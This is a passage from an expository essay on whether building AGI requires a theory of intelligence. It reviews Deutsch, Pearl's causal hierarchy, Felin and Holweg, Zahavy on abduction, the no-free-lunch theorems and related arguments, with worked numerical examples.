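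Deutsch adds that technology hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years. If people had been using their creativity to innovate, each innovation would have made others possible and progress would have accelerated. In a typical generation nobody gained from progress, so selection must have favoured brains that were good at acquiring existing culture. He thinks early societies also trained children so harshly to conform that the children stopped wanting to try anything new. This is speculative, and small populations might explain the slow progress just as well. Deutsch replies that population has never been the main factor and offers ancient Athens as a counterexample.

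If Deutsch's account is right, blind search has already produced theorists once, while selecting for something else. He calls our ancestors' evolution "the only known case of thought starting up anywhere in the universe". In Nautilus he suggests that explainers can probably arise only after living things that have no explanations. He also considers evolving an AGI from apelike AIs in a virtual world. He objects that the experiment would cause vast suffering and might produce another static culture, but neither objection is a reason to think it impossible.

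The claim that search is hopelessly slow would be easier to defend. In the forum discussion, one person proposes generating and testing random hypotheses, and another compares this to a Go program that examines every possible sequence of moves. But the speed of a search depends on how well it is guided, and Deutsch gives no estimate.

Deutsch is more convincing when he says that a successful search might leave us with a mind we didn't understand. In an interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he was asked what would be a sign of progress towards AGI. He answered that it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, rather than anything in the machine. Such a work would show what engineers understand, but a machine could build theories before anyone had written it. In Naval's *If You Can’t Program It, You Haven’t Understood It*, Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's ideas, cites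 Deutsch's saying "If you can't program it, you haven't understood it". Hall concludes from it that nobody can program intelligence without understanding it, but the saying implies only that anyone who understands intelligence can program it.

Hall also says that evolutionary algorithms don't produce the increasing complexity that living things show, so nobody has yet programmed evolution by natural selection either. This is a bigger problem for the existence argument, because rerunning evolution might then need a better theory of evolution, even if it needs no theory of intelligence. Clune's *AI-GAs* is consistent with this worry, since it says that researchers had done little work on generating learning environments automatically.

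### The dispute with Bayesians

Bayesians hold that a reasoner should give each theory T a probability and revise it when evidence E arrives:

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E)

Deutsch objects that the rule can only choose among existing guesses or adjust them. Suppose an astronomer in 1900 gives Vulcan a 70% chance and Hall's law 30%. Failed searches for Vulcan will raise the probability of Hall's law. General relativity, which nobody has thought of yet, starts with a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it.

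Bayesians in the forum discussion answer with Solomonoff induction, a method that begins with every computable hypothesis, each written as a program. It weights a program of ℓ bits by 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much, and it drops programs that contradict the data. The list includes every computable theory, so in principle the objection fails. But no computer can carry out the full method, and even a crude version takes an enormous amount of computation. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters, and running them all at a billion billion a second would take 80,000 years. A workable version has to guess which programs to try first, which again raises Deutsch's question about where good guesses come from.

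He also denies that a theory's merit is a probability. In a passage quoted in *The worldview of David Deutsch*, he says that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet together they contain much of what physicists understand. This refutes the view that theories should be ranked by probability alone. But a Bayesian can be sure that Newton's theory is false and still think it highly probable that its predictions are accurate enough for navigation.

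Deutsch has also worked on a theorem of Popper and the philosopher David Miller, which he discusses in Mindscape's *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*. Any hypothesis h is equivalent to "h or e" together with "h or not e". Evidence e makes the first part certain. Popper and Miller took the second to be the part of h that goes beyond the evidence, and its probability changes by

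−(1 − P(e)) × (1 − P(h | e))

which is never positive. For a fair die, let h be "it shows 2" and e "it shows an even number". Learning e raises the probability of h from 1/6 to 1/3, but lowers that of "2 or odd" from 2/3 to 1/3. Popper and Miller concluded that evidence never supports what a theory adds to it. The usual reply accepts the algebra and denies that "h or not e" is what the theory adds.

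Popper's followers disagree about what this means for machine learning. Miller, in *Machine Guessing I*, holds that all knowledge ultimately depends on blind conjecture, and dismisses the idea that work in AI upsets Popper's philosophy. Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, argue that most AI algorithms already work by evolutionary trial and error, as Popper thought science did. Vaden Masrani's critique, in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, opens with Popper's praise for the critic who tries to anticipate the mistakes in his own conjectures. Gradient descent corrects errors only after measuring them. But a trained network might anticipate its mistakes, and Popper's account of knowledge gives no reason why trial and error couldn't produce such a network.

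### Deutsch on language models

Deutsch uses language models and likes them. He told Sana that they perhaps double his writing speed, but he called their direction "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-president, replied that the models' output looks very like ours, and that since engineers roughly copied the neuron, the simplest explanation is that the models do what we do. Deutsch answered that people also do mindless things with a well-defined objective, such as adding 357 to 753, but that a gardener works out what the garden should be while working on it.

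David Deutsch discussed a possible test for AGI with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman imagined a future GPT-8 that worked out quantum gravity, which would unite quantum theory with general relativity, and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose the problem. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch still held that nobody can test for AGI as one tests software, but he accepted that this would be convincing evidence. A language model's achievements could therefore persuade him before anyone has a theory of creativity. The theory of gravity would be better evidence than the story, because physicists could check it against new observations, whereas a model trained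 on scientists' memoirs might write a plausible account of its motives without having had any.

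## The view that learning from data gives prediction but not theory

Deutsch objects to training a program towards a fixed goal. Other critics think the problem is what the program learns from. In their view, a system can learn from past observations which things usually occur together, but it can't learn why, however many observations it has. The most rigorous version of this argument comes from the mathematics of causation. Later versions draw on the history of the aeroplane and of general relativity.

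### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels.

Seeing is the lowest level. A shop can learn from its sales records that people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. To do this, it estimates P(y | x), the probability of y (buying floss) among the cases where x (buying toothpaste) happened to occur.

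The next level, doing, covers questions such as what will happen to sales if the shop doubles its prices. The records may include days when prices were high, but something made them high, perhaps a shortage, and customers may react differently when the owner simply raises them. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when somebody sets x.

The top level is imagining what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. The notation P(y_x | x′, y′) means the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

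Pearl's central claim is that information from a lower level can't settle a question at a higher one. Imagine two lamps, X and Y, in the window of a house across the street. Each is on (1) half the time, and they are in the same state 80% of the time. So both are on with probability 0.4, both are off with probability 0.4, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.1. When X is on, Y is on with probability

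P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Now somebody goes into the house and switches X on by hand. If X controls Y, then P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.8. If Y controls X, or a hidden timer controls both, switching X by hand doesn't affect Y, so the probability is 0.5. Without this intervention, an observer across the street would write the same logbook in all three cases. A network trained on the logbook would therefore receive the same errors and gradients in each case, so training couldn't push it towards the right answer. Pearl adds that a cleverer loss function wouldn't help if it measured only some property of the observed data.

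A small experiment can quickly settle whether X controls Y. In twenty trials with X switched on by hand, Y should be on about sixteen times if X controls it and about ten times if it doesn't. Finding Y on sixteen times would be 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 47 times as probable if X controls Y as if it doesn't.

Experiments still leave questions at the third level open. Suppose that in a drug trial, half the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. The results would be the same, but a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway in the first case and stayed ill in the second. Nobody can rerun her illness without the drug to find out, so choosing between the two explanations requires some account of how the drug works.

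### Assumptions, actions and other people's experiments

Pearl doesn't say that observations are useless for questions about doing. They can answer such questions when combined with causal assumptions. Suppose a drug is worthless, half of all patients have a mild form of the disease, and 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones recover. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the mild cases but only 20% of the severe ones. Then 82% of treated patients recover, against 58% of the untreated, and the drug looks excellent. If Z, the severity, is the only thing that influences both treatment and recovery, a standard formula removes the illusion:

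P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

The answer is 70% with or without the drug. But the records of these three variables can't confirm the assumption about Z. With more variables, data can rule out some causal diagrams, though more than one usually remains. Pearl concludes that learning machines need a causal model to guide them.

This doesn't explain where the model comes from. Pearl compares machine learning to natural selection, a slow process that gave eagles their eyesight but, he says, can't explain how people built telescopes within about a thousand years. He credits the telescopes to a mental model of the world that people could alter in imagination. But natural selection also produced the brains that hold such models. Animals act, and the consequences determine which of them leave descendants, so natural selection isn't limited to passively recorded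 data.

The same goes for any machine that acts. Pearl's limit comes from the data, so a person with only the logbook would face it too. Pearl accepts that children learn the effects of actions by playing with things, and that AI planners can learn them by acting. The limit therefore doesn't apply to a reinforcement learning system that can flip the switches.

Language models look like a harder case because they are trained mostly to predict text that people wrote, but some of that text describes experiments. Although reading "We switched X on twenty times and Y lit up sixteen times" is only observing, the sentence reports the results of doing. A model that can use such reports has second-level information about those lamps, though not about lamps that nobody has tested.

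It might learn how to test them, though. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) examines systems that learn only from data they didn't influence and can act only afterwards. These systems could acquire strategies for discovering causes, particularly when the training data included explanations. With the lamps, the strategy would be to switch X on several times, count how often Y lights up, and use X to control Y only if the count is high. A learner can copy this routine from records of other people's tests and apply it to new lamps. Pearl's limit still holds, because the learner gets the decisive information from its own actions. According to the paper, passive learning isn't as good as active learning, and hidden common causes, such as the timer, remain a problem.

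The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch, who defended theory-free machine learning in 2015, goes further in *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), arguing that training on text already resembles experimenting. In the "method of difference", an experimenter compares two cases that are alike except in one respect. If flipping one switch turns on the light, that switch is relevant. Language models get similar comparisons from varied text. After "the English word 'dog' translates to the German", the next word is "Hund". Replacing "German" with "French" changes the next word to "chien", but replacing "word" with "token" leaves it as "Hund". A network that misses either fact makes worse predictions, so gradient descent pushes it towards learning which words make a difference.

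Pietsch's argument is philosophical, not experimental, and he accepts that the text a model learns from may vary too little to show which changes matter. For example, if every sentence that swaps "dog" for "cat" also swaps "German" for "French", the model can't separate the effects of the two swaps.

A more basic difficulty is that the best predictor of something need not be its cause. Pietsch gives the example of a street that is wet exactly when it rains, while the presence of people in raincoats matches the wet street only 95% of the time. He says a good predictor will learn to ignore the raincoats. It will, but because rain predicts the wet street better, not because rain causes it. If the only rain gauge were right 90% of the time, the predictor would rely more on the raincoats. And a system asked to predict rain would rely on the wet street, although hosing down a street doesn't make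 it rain. Training a language model this way finds what makes a difference to the next word. That matches what makes a difference in the world only when the writers of the training text had already worked out the causes or had written down enough of their experiments.

### Evidence that doesn't exist yet

An agent that can experiment still has to choose which experiment to run. The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, think learning from data fails at this step. In their view, a system that fits its beliefs to the evidence it has will stay close to the past. People sometimes believe something before there is evidence for it, or despite evidence against it, and then go out and produce the evidence. Felin and Holweg call this gap between belief and existing evidence a "data-belief asymmetry".

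Felin and Holweg's main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that people never would. The astronomer Simon Newcomb agreed in 1901, and the physicist Lord Kelvin said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in flying machines. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896. In 1903 Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure. Felin and Holweg argue that anyone who had followed the evidence would have given up, but Wilbur Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

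The Wright brothers also studied birds, but they watched how birds positioned their wings in a turn. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and worked on each. For example, they found in a wind tunnel that Lilienthal's tables overestimated lift. The best part of the argument is that the Wrights' ideas about how flight works determined what they measured. LeConte had access to the same birds, and nothing about a bird indicates whether its weight or its wing position is the relevant fact.

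The argument about belief is weaker. Lilienthal and Langley also believed in flight, so belief can't explain why the Wrights succeeded. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the example "opportunistically", and that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a belief is deluded or just early. Some of the evidence also supported flight, since Lilienthal had made many successful glides before the one that killed him.

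An inventor also doesn't have to believe an idea will work to try it. If she gives flight a 5% chance and expects success to be worth 100 times the cost of the attempt, the expected return is 0.05 × 100 = 5 times the cost. She can believe exactly what the evidence supports and still build the wind tunnel. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often build in a similar preference for actions with uncertain results.

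### What would a language model have said in 1633?

Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything written up to 1633, the year the Catholic Church put Galileo on trial. They argue that its answers would follow the majority of its sources, denying that the Earth goes round the Sun and describing Galileo as deluded, but would be more favorable to Tycho Brahe's astrology. Their reason is that a language model has no access to truth except through how often people have written something. Researchers can now try something similar by training models only on old texts.

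This treats the model as a poll of its training data, which isn't quite how prediction works. Suppose that in some context a fraction y of the training texts continue with a given word, and the model gives that word a probability x. The usual loss, averaged over those texts, is

L = −y ln x − (1 − y) ln(1 − x)

Pietsch shows that this is smallest when x = y, so the model does learn frequencies, but it learns them separately for each context. If 95% of the books on the subject put the Earth at the centre, the model may well give that answer to a plain question. But to predict the pages of Galileo's *Dialogue* (1632), it would have to follow the arguments for a moving Earth, so it would have some grasp of both systems. The difficulty is getting from there to a well-founded preference for one of them.

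Rosco Hunter replied to an early version of the paper in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024), published on his personal website. He asked the language model Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, and it said no. When he told it to answer as a creative scientist who develops theories about unexpected phenomena, it suggested that consciousness might arise from the quantum states of the table's particles. So a prompt is enough to make a model produce claims that go beyond the evidence. Hunter argues that a system could also test such claims by learning to predict the next appropriate action, since an experiment is a sequence of actions, much as a text is a sequence of words. He concedes that a model unable to act on its environment can't gain new knowledge of it.

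The conscious table isn't an encouraging example, because the same kind of prompt would produce any amount of astrology, while Felin and Holweg wanted an unusual belief that leads to a good experiment. But by their own account, people can't reliably pick out the good beliefs in advance either. People learn which beliefs are good mostly by running experiments, and Hunter is right that nothing about prediction prevents a machine from running them too. Tests are needed to show how well machines choose experiments.

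In a footnote, Felin and Holweg limit their claim to AI "in its past and current state", which in 2024 meant systems much weaker than today's. Their paper appeared in *Strategy Science*. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, an essay introducing a 2026 issue of the same journal, cites them and still lists causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations. But it also argues that a yes-or-no question misses too much, and it separates what AI can do from how much an organisation should let it decide.

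### Abduction

Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher, helped develop AlphaProof, the theorem-proving system that Silver and Sutton admire. He nevertheless thinks language models lack an ability that science requires. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) takes its terms from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who described three kinds of inference using a Rule, a Case and a Result. In a computer program, the Rule corresponds to a function, the Case to its input and the Result to its output.

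The discovery of Neptune can illustrate all three. The Rule is that planets pull one another off course, the Case is that there is a planet beyond Uranus, and the Result is that Uranus strays from its predicted path.

- Deduction goes from Rule and Case to Result. If planets pull one another and there is a planet out there, Uranus will stray. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises.
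- Induction goes from Cases and Results to a Rule. After seeing many planets disturbed by their neighbours, one concludes that planets pull one another.
- Abduction goes from Rule and Result to a Case. Uranus is straying, and an unseen planet would explain it, so perhaps there is one.

Le Verrier found Neptune by abduction, and came to believe in Vulcan the same way. Zahavy adds that abduction may produce a new Rule instead of a Case. The term therefore covers two different achievements. Neptune was another object of a familiar kind, whereas general relativity replaced the law of gravity. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produced general relativity.

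### How Einstein got to general relativity

Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity implies that no influence travels faster than light. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, so the two theories conflict. In 1907, while writing a review of relativity, Einstein had what he called the happiest thought of his life, that a man falling from a roof doesn't feel his own weight.

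The thought gave meaning to an old coincidence. Mass appears twice in Newton's account of a falling body. Its inertial mass mᵢ measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls it. Therefore

mᵢa = m_g g, so a = (m_g / mᵢ) g

All bodies fall alike only if their gravitational and inertial masses are always in the same proportion. Experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion, according to Zahavy, but Newton's theory doesn't explain it. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box in deep space, with the floor accelerating upwards at g. When she lets go of a hammer and a feather from the same height, no force acts on either, and the floor reaches both at the same moment, so to her they seem to fall together. If gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, as Einstein proposed in his equivalence principle, it's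 no coincidence that everything falls alike.

The principle also has consequences that nobody had observed. Light takes a hundred-millionth of a second to cross a box three metres wide. In that time the accelerating floor gains

½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres

on it, so the physicist sees the beam bend downwards by that amount. Gravity must therefore bend light too. The distance is less than the width of a proton, and no one in 1907 could have noticed it in a laboratory.

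The rest took eight years. Einstein realised in 1912 that he needed the mathematics of curved space, and asked his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, for help. They soon found equations very close to the final ones. But they wrongly concluded that these equations didn't give Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging, and they published a worse theory in 1913. Einstein abandoned it in 1915 and sent the Prussian Academy four papers that November, one a week. He explained Mercury's orbit in the third and presented the finished theory in the fourth.

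### Was there nothing to learn from?

Zahavy argues that a system trained to reduce its errors would never have started toward general relativity, because Newton's theory left hardly any error to reduce and the starlight measurements that supported Einstein came later. Mercury's orbit supports this argument to some extent. Mercury travels through about 538 million arcseconds in a century, and Newton's theory leaves 43 of them unexplained, or eight parts in a hundred million. The usual loss function squares this error, giving about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Nearly any other improvement to a model of the planets would have reduced the loss more.

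But that depends on how errors are scored. A score that compared each error with the precision of the instruments would have shown clearly that Mercury's motion was anomalous, as astronomers recognized. Hall's law would have improved that score too, however, and Zahavy himself says that a program looking for compact descriptions might have selected an extra planet, Vulcan, over curved space.

Prediction errors weren't the only sign of trouble with Newton's gravity. According to Zahavy, Einstein was prompted by a conflict between it and the theory of electromagnetism. Zahavy grants that an AI built to look for inconsistencies in the scientific literature could plausibly have spotted such a contradiction, much as software finds a bug. He also grants that a current language model, given the assumptions Einstein had in 1915, could plausibly derive general relativity, and that existing systems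 could in theory catch an error like Grossmann's. So by his account, machines might manage the beginning of the work and most of the end, which leaves the step in between, from the contradiction to the equivalence principle.

Even there, "structurally incapable" is hard to defend. Zahavy says that an existing test, ARC, measures the explanatory leap. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to guess the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Zahavy concludes that the solver must use abduction, because there are too few examples for statistics and no instructions to reason from. If so, a language model that solves new ARC puzzles is capable of abduction, and models have become much better at solving them. An ARC rule is far smaller than a theory of gravity, but this is a difference in difficulty, and a structural barrier should stop small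 leaps as well as large ones.

Zahavy replies that ARC lacks the physical side of Einstein's thinking. Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, and Zahavy thinks he worked from the remembered sensation of weight, which a system trained on text doesn't have. This argument relies heavily on Einstein's description of his own mind. What happens in the box also follows from Newton's laws in two lines, so a machine could calculate it without having felt anything. Earlier physicists also knew what falling felt like, and if sensation had been what was missing, one of them would probably have found the principle sooner.

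Ian Leslie, a British writer sympathetic to Zahavy, suggests a more plausible candidate, passionate belief. In *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, Leslie (2026) stresses that Einstein couldn't accept a universe with separate laws for gravity and electromagnetism. Similarly, Michael Faraday's Christian belief in an orderly creation led him to look for unity among apparently separate forces. Such convictions helped scientists decide where to search when the data gave no guidance. They can also mislead. Kepler was just as convinced, wrongly, that the five regular solids fix the spacing of the planets. Such a conviction works as an inductive bias, a preference for some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Leslie doubts whether a machine can have a passionate belief. But trained networks do have inductive biases, and we can find out whether any are as useful as Einstein's only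 by looking at what the networks discover.

### Would a simulated world help?

Zahavy's remedy is to give AI systems interactive "world models", which are learned simulations of physical surroundings. He distinguishes two kinds of Google DeepMind system. Veo generates video, and shows an apple falling because unsupported things usually fall in the videos it learned from. Genie generates scenes in which a user can act. An AI with a better version of Genie could cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens, as Einstein did in his head.

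This would let a system practise doing as well as seeing, but only inside the simulation. If the simulator learned from recordings, it faces the problem of the two lamps. When the system switches on X in the simulation, Y may come on 80% or 50% of the time, depending on a guess that the recordings couldn't confirm or rule out. A simulator trained on everyday scenes will also behave as Newton's laws predict, to within the width of a proton, so it can't contain evidence for any other theory. Zahavy could answer that Einstein's imaginary box contained no new evidence either, and was useful because it suggested an idea. That's fair, but a written description of the box might suggest the idea too.

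Zahavy proposes the remedy only for the physical sciences. In mathematics, he says, abstract structures could take the place of the physical world. A machine can explore those structures directly. In physics, a machine would need instruments and, like the Wright brothers, would have to decide what to measure with them.

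## The view that no search is free of theory

Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that every learner needs guidance beyond its data, because past observations alone never determine what to expect next. Faraday's faith in an orderly creation gave him such guidance. Evolution and machine learning have both produced things that cope with new situations, so on this view both must have begun with assumptions, and no search that works is theory-free.

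### No free lunch

The mathematical argument comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds. A learner predicts from these three features whether a bowl will be tasty (1) or not (0). A rule gives each kind a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

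Suppose the learner has tasted two kinds. Only 2⁶ = 64 rules fit both results. For any kind it hasn't tasted, 32 of those rules give 0 and 32 give 1, because every rule has a partner that differs from it only on that kind. So any guess is right under half of the remaining rules. More tasting doesn't change this. After six kinds, four rules remain. Whatever the learner guesses about the last two kinds, both guesses are right under one rule, one is right under two rules, and neither is right under the fourth, so the average is still 50%.

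In general, let there be n possible inputs and k possible labels, and let the learner see the labels of m inputs. Then k^(n−m) rules fit what it has seen, and k^(n−m−1) of them give any particular label to a particular unseen input. The share is

k^(n−m−1) / k^(n−m) = 1/k

For two labels, write A(S) for the rule that a learning algorithm A chooses after seeing the sample S, and L for that rule's error rate on inputs outside S. If all true rules f are equally likely, the expected error is

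E_f[L(A(S))] = 1/2

for every algorithm A. This includes the perverse algorithm that always expects the opposite of what has happened so far.

### What "equally likely" assumes

Treating all 256 rules as equally likely amounts to deciding the taste of each kind of bowl by a separate coin toss. The taste of one kind then carries no information about another, so nobody can learn. Wolpert accepted that some algorithms do better than others in practice, but he held that reasoning alone can't justify favouring one, and that anyone who does so has to show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert hasn't justified his own assumption, and has to do that first.

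*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product. In the simplest case, one multiplies the learner's success under each rule by the probability of that rule, and adds the results. Suppose the learner has liked a hot bowl, disliked a cold one, and guesses that hot bowls are the tasty ones. If that rule has a probability of 1/2 and the other 63 share the rest equally, the learner is right about a new kind with probability

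1/2 + 1/2 × 31/63 ≈ 0.75

A learner that guesses the opposite is right only 25% of the time. The same preference for temperature would not help in the world of coin tosses, and would do harm in a world where cold bowls were usually the tasty ones.

A weaker result holds even without the assumption of equal likelihood. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a world in which it does badly and some other learner does well. In one such world, each new label is the opposite of the learner's guess, and a different learner that happens to start with those labels gets everything right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that every learner that works from data alone has an inductive bias, and this much of the argument seems secure. They add that many standard algorithms are not of this type, because the user must also supply a model, which brings in the bias.

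### Natural selection needed a bias too

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, apply the theorem to evolution. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each with a fixed response to every number from 0 to 18. The responses are also numbers from 0 to 18. One number arrives each day, and only the creatures that respond with that same number survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the population began with every possible set of responses in equal shares, and the fourth number is a new one, one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection has removed the creatures that failed on the old numbers without making the survivors any better at new ones.

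Now let one founder in a thousand have a simple mechanism that returns whatever number it receives, and let the rest be as before. The first three days kill all but 1 in 19³ = 6,859 of the others and none of the copiers. The copiers then make up

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999/6,859) ≈ 87%

of the population, and about 88% of all the creatures survive the fourth day. A slight bias at the start was enough for selection to work with, but selection couldn't have supplied the bias itself. Nor could experience with earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for meta-learning by treating each past problem as one observation and the next problem as the unseen label.

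They suggest that the original bias came from chemistry. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing mechanisms, and simple arrangements turn up more often than complicated ones. This bias is an assumption in the sense that evolution would have failed in a world that didn't suit it. But it isn't a theory, because molecules in a pond don't contain an account of anything. So the theorem that every search needs a bias doesn't rule out a search without theory.

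### A preference for simplicity

Solomonoff's method, which gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), is the most general bias that anyone has proposed. It also comes with a guarantee. Suppose the method gives some rival predictor a weight w. The probability that the whole mixture assigns to any sequence of data is then at least w times the probability that the rival assigns to it. Taking logarithms,

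loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the rival + log₂(1/w)

A forecaster loses one bit when it gives a 50% chance to something that then happens. If the rival is a program of 100 bits, the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than the rival does, however long the data continue. So if any short program predicts the world well, the mixture soon will too.

But a program's length depends on the programming language. The formula

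x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping the remainder after division by 19

also returns 4, 8 and 11 for those three numbers, and it returns 9 for 0. It looks like a contrived alternative to "return x". Someone could design a language in which the formula is a single command and "return x" takes a page. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference at all counts as a preference for simplicity in a suitable language. They propose to measure length relative to all the information a learner already has. "Text of *Hamlet*" is a short description of 30,000 words for somebody who owns the play, and useless to somebody who doesn't. A predictor can then beat the method by much only if its code contains additional information about the data. They don't claim that the method will predict accurately, only that nothing realistic will do much better.

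No computer can run it, so it matters whether real networks have a similar bias. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They generated number sequences from arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence grew longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 were more strongly biased toward simple sequences.

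GPT-3 could have acquired this preference from its training text. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested an untrained version of GPT-2, an older model, with random parameters. It produced repetitive sequences of ten binary symbols, such as 0000000000 or 0101010101, far more often than coin tosses would. In another experiment, they turned tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures, with one pixel for each column, and used these pictures to train networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well, although the pictures did not resemble photographs.

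They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems are no argument against automating science, because real data are mostly simple and networks are biased toward simple patterns. This explains how one design can learn so many things. But a bias toward repetition falls far short of the ability to find the law of gravity, and Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the usual design for language models, can't carry out many short algorithms because they do a limited amount of computation on each input. Ebtekar and colleagues also ask why a bias that has suited past data should suit future data, which is Hume's problem of induction and applies to people as much as to machines.

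### Theory in the data, the labels and the goal

The philosopher Mel Andrews reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how scientists use machine learning. Chris Anderson's *Wired* article, "The End of Theory", takes the opposite view. *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (Hammoudeh, Tedmori and Obeid, 2019) summarises it as the claim that correlations are enough for knowledge, even without a model that anyone can interpret. One of Anderson's examples was Google, which ranked web pages by the links to them without knowing why one page was better than another. But counting links is a sensible way to rank pages only if people tend to link to pages they find useful, and Google's founders had to come up with that assumption themselves.

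Andrews (2023), in *The Devil in the Data*, disputes the claim that machine learning, unlike older scientific modelling, does without theory. A later version, *The Immortal Science of ML* (2025), traces this claim to a "theory-free ideal", the belief that science becomes more objective when researchers keep their own ideas out of it. Andrews finds researchers' ideas at every stage of machine learning. Researchers decide what to measure and leave out. Labels record human judgements about how to categorise things. The loss function expresses what the researchers want the system to learn.

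Andrews's main example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's very successful system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers built a lot of biology into it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape is hard to work out from the sequence. Biologists knew that if two distant positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they may touch in the folded protein, so the designers gave the network aligned sequences of related proteins. They also gave it known structures of similar proteins and added terms to the loss function that penalised impossible chemical bonds.

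Andrews contrasts it with a method for plotting the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Software compresses the measurements into a two-dimensional picture, and researchers look for clusters. Some recommend the method because it doesn't depend on anyone's hypothesis. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried it on data whose shape they already knew. The picture obscured that shape and showed clusters that weren't in the data. The software relied on assumptions about which distances matter, but its users hadn't examined them.

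This is convincing against Anderson but less so against theory-free search in general, because Andrews uses "theory" very broadly, to include any concept that lets someone treat two experiences as instances of the same thing. By that standard, a frog that snaps at flies has a theory of flies. Termine and colleagues also object that calling all such work "theory-laden" obscures a difference, because researchers rely on their field's theories when they apply and interpret a model but can often build and train one fairly independently of them. Everything AlphaFold's designers built into it was about proteins, so AlphaFold shows that knowledge of a subject helps a system make predictions about that subject. It has little bearing on whether anyone needs a theory of intelligence to produce an agent that builds theories.

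### What infants start with

Nativists think that people themselves begin life with a lot of knowledge. Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, argues that infants have "core knowledge" of objects, agents, number and space. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds watched a screen swing up and backwards towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box than when it stopped at the box. They apparently expected the box to still exist and to be solid.

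Five months is long enough to learn something about boxes, so this doesn't prove the expectation is innate. Newly hatched chicks are better evidence. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reported in 2011 that chicks with no experience of hidden objects looked for a missing object behind a screen large enough to hide it, rather than one that was too small.

In "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" (2017), Brenden Lake and three colleagues proposed that machines need "start-up software", including an intuitive physics and an intuitive psychology, and should learn by building causal models rather than by matching patterns. They pointed to a DeepMind system that had played each of a set of Atari games for about 924 hours, compared with about two hours for a human player, and still did badly at *Frostbite*. That gap has since shrunk. In 2021, EfficientZero outscored people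 on the typical game in a set of 26 after two hours of play on each, without being given an intuitive physics. Lake and his colleagues also took no position on whether children are born with the start-up software or acquire it early, so their proposal is compatible with a search that finds it.

### The genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in "A Critique of Pure Learning" (2019) that genes can't contain a wiring diagram of the human brain. Take 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ requires about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections needs

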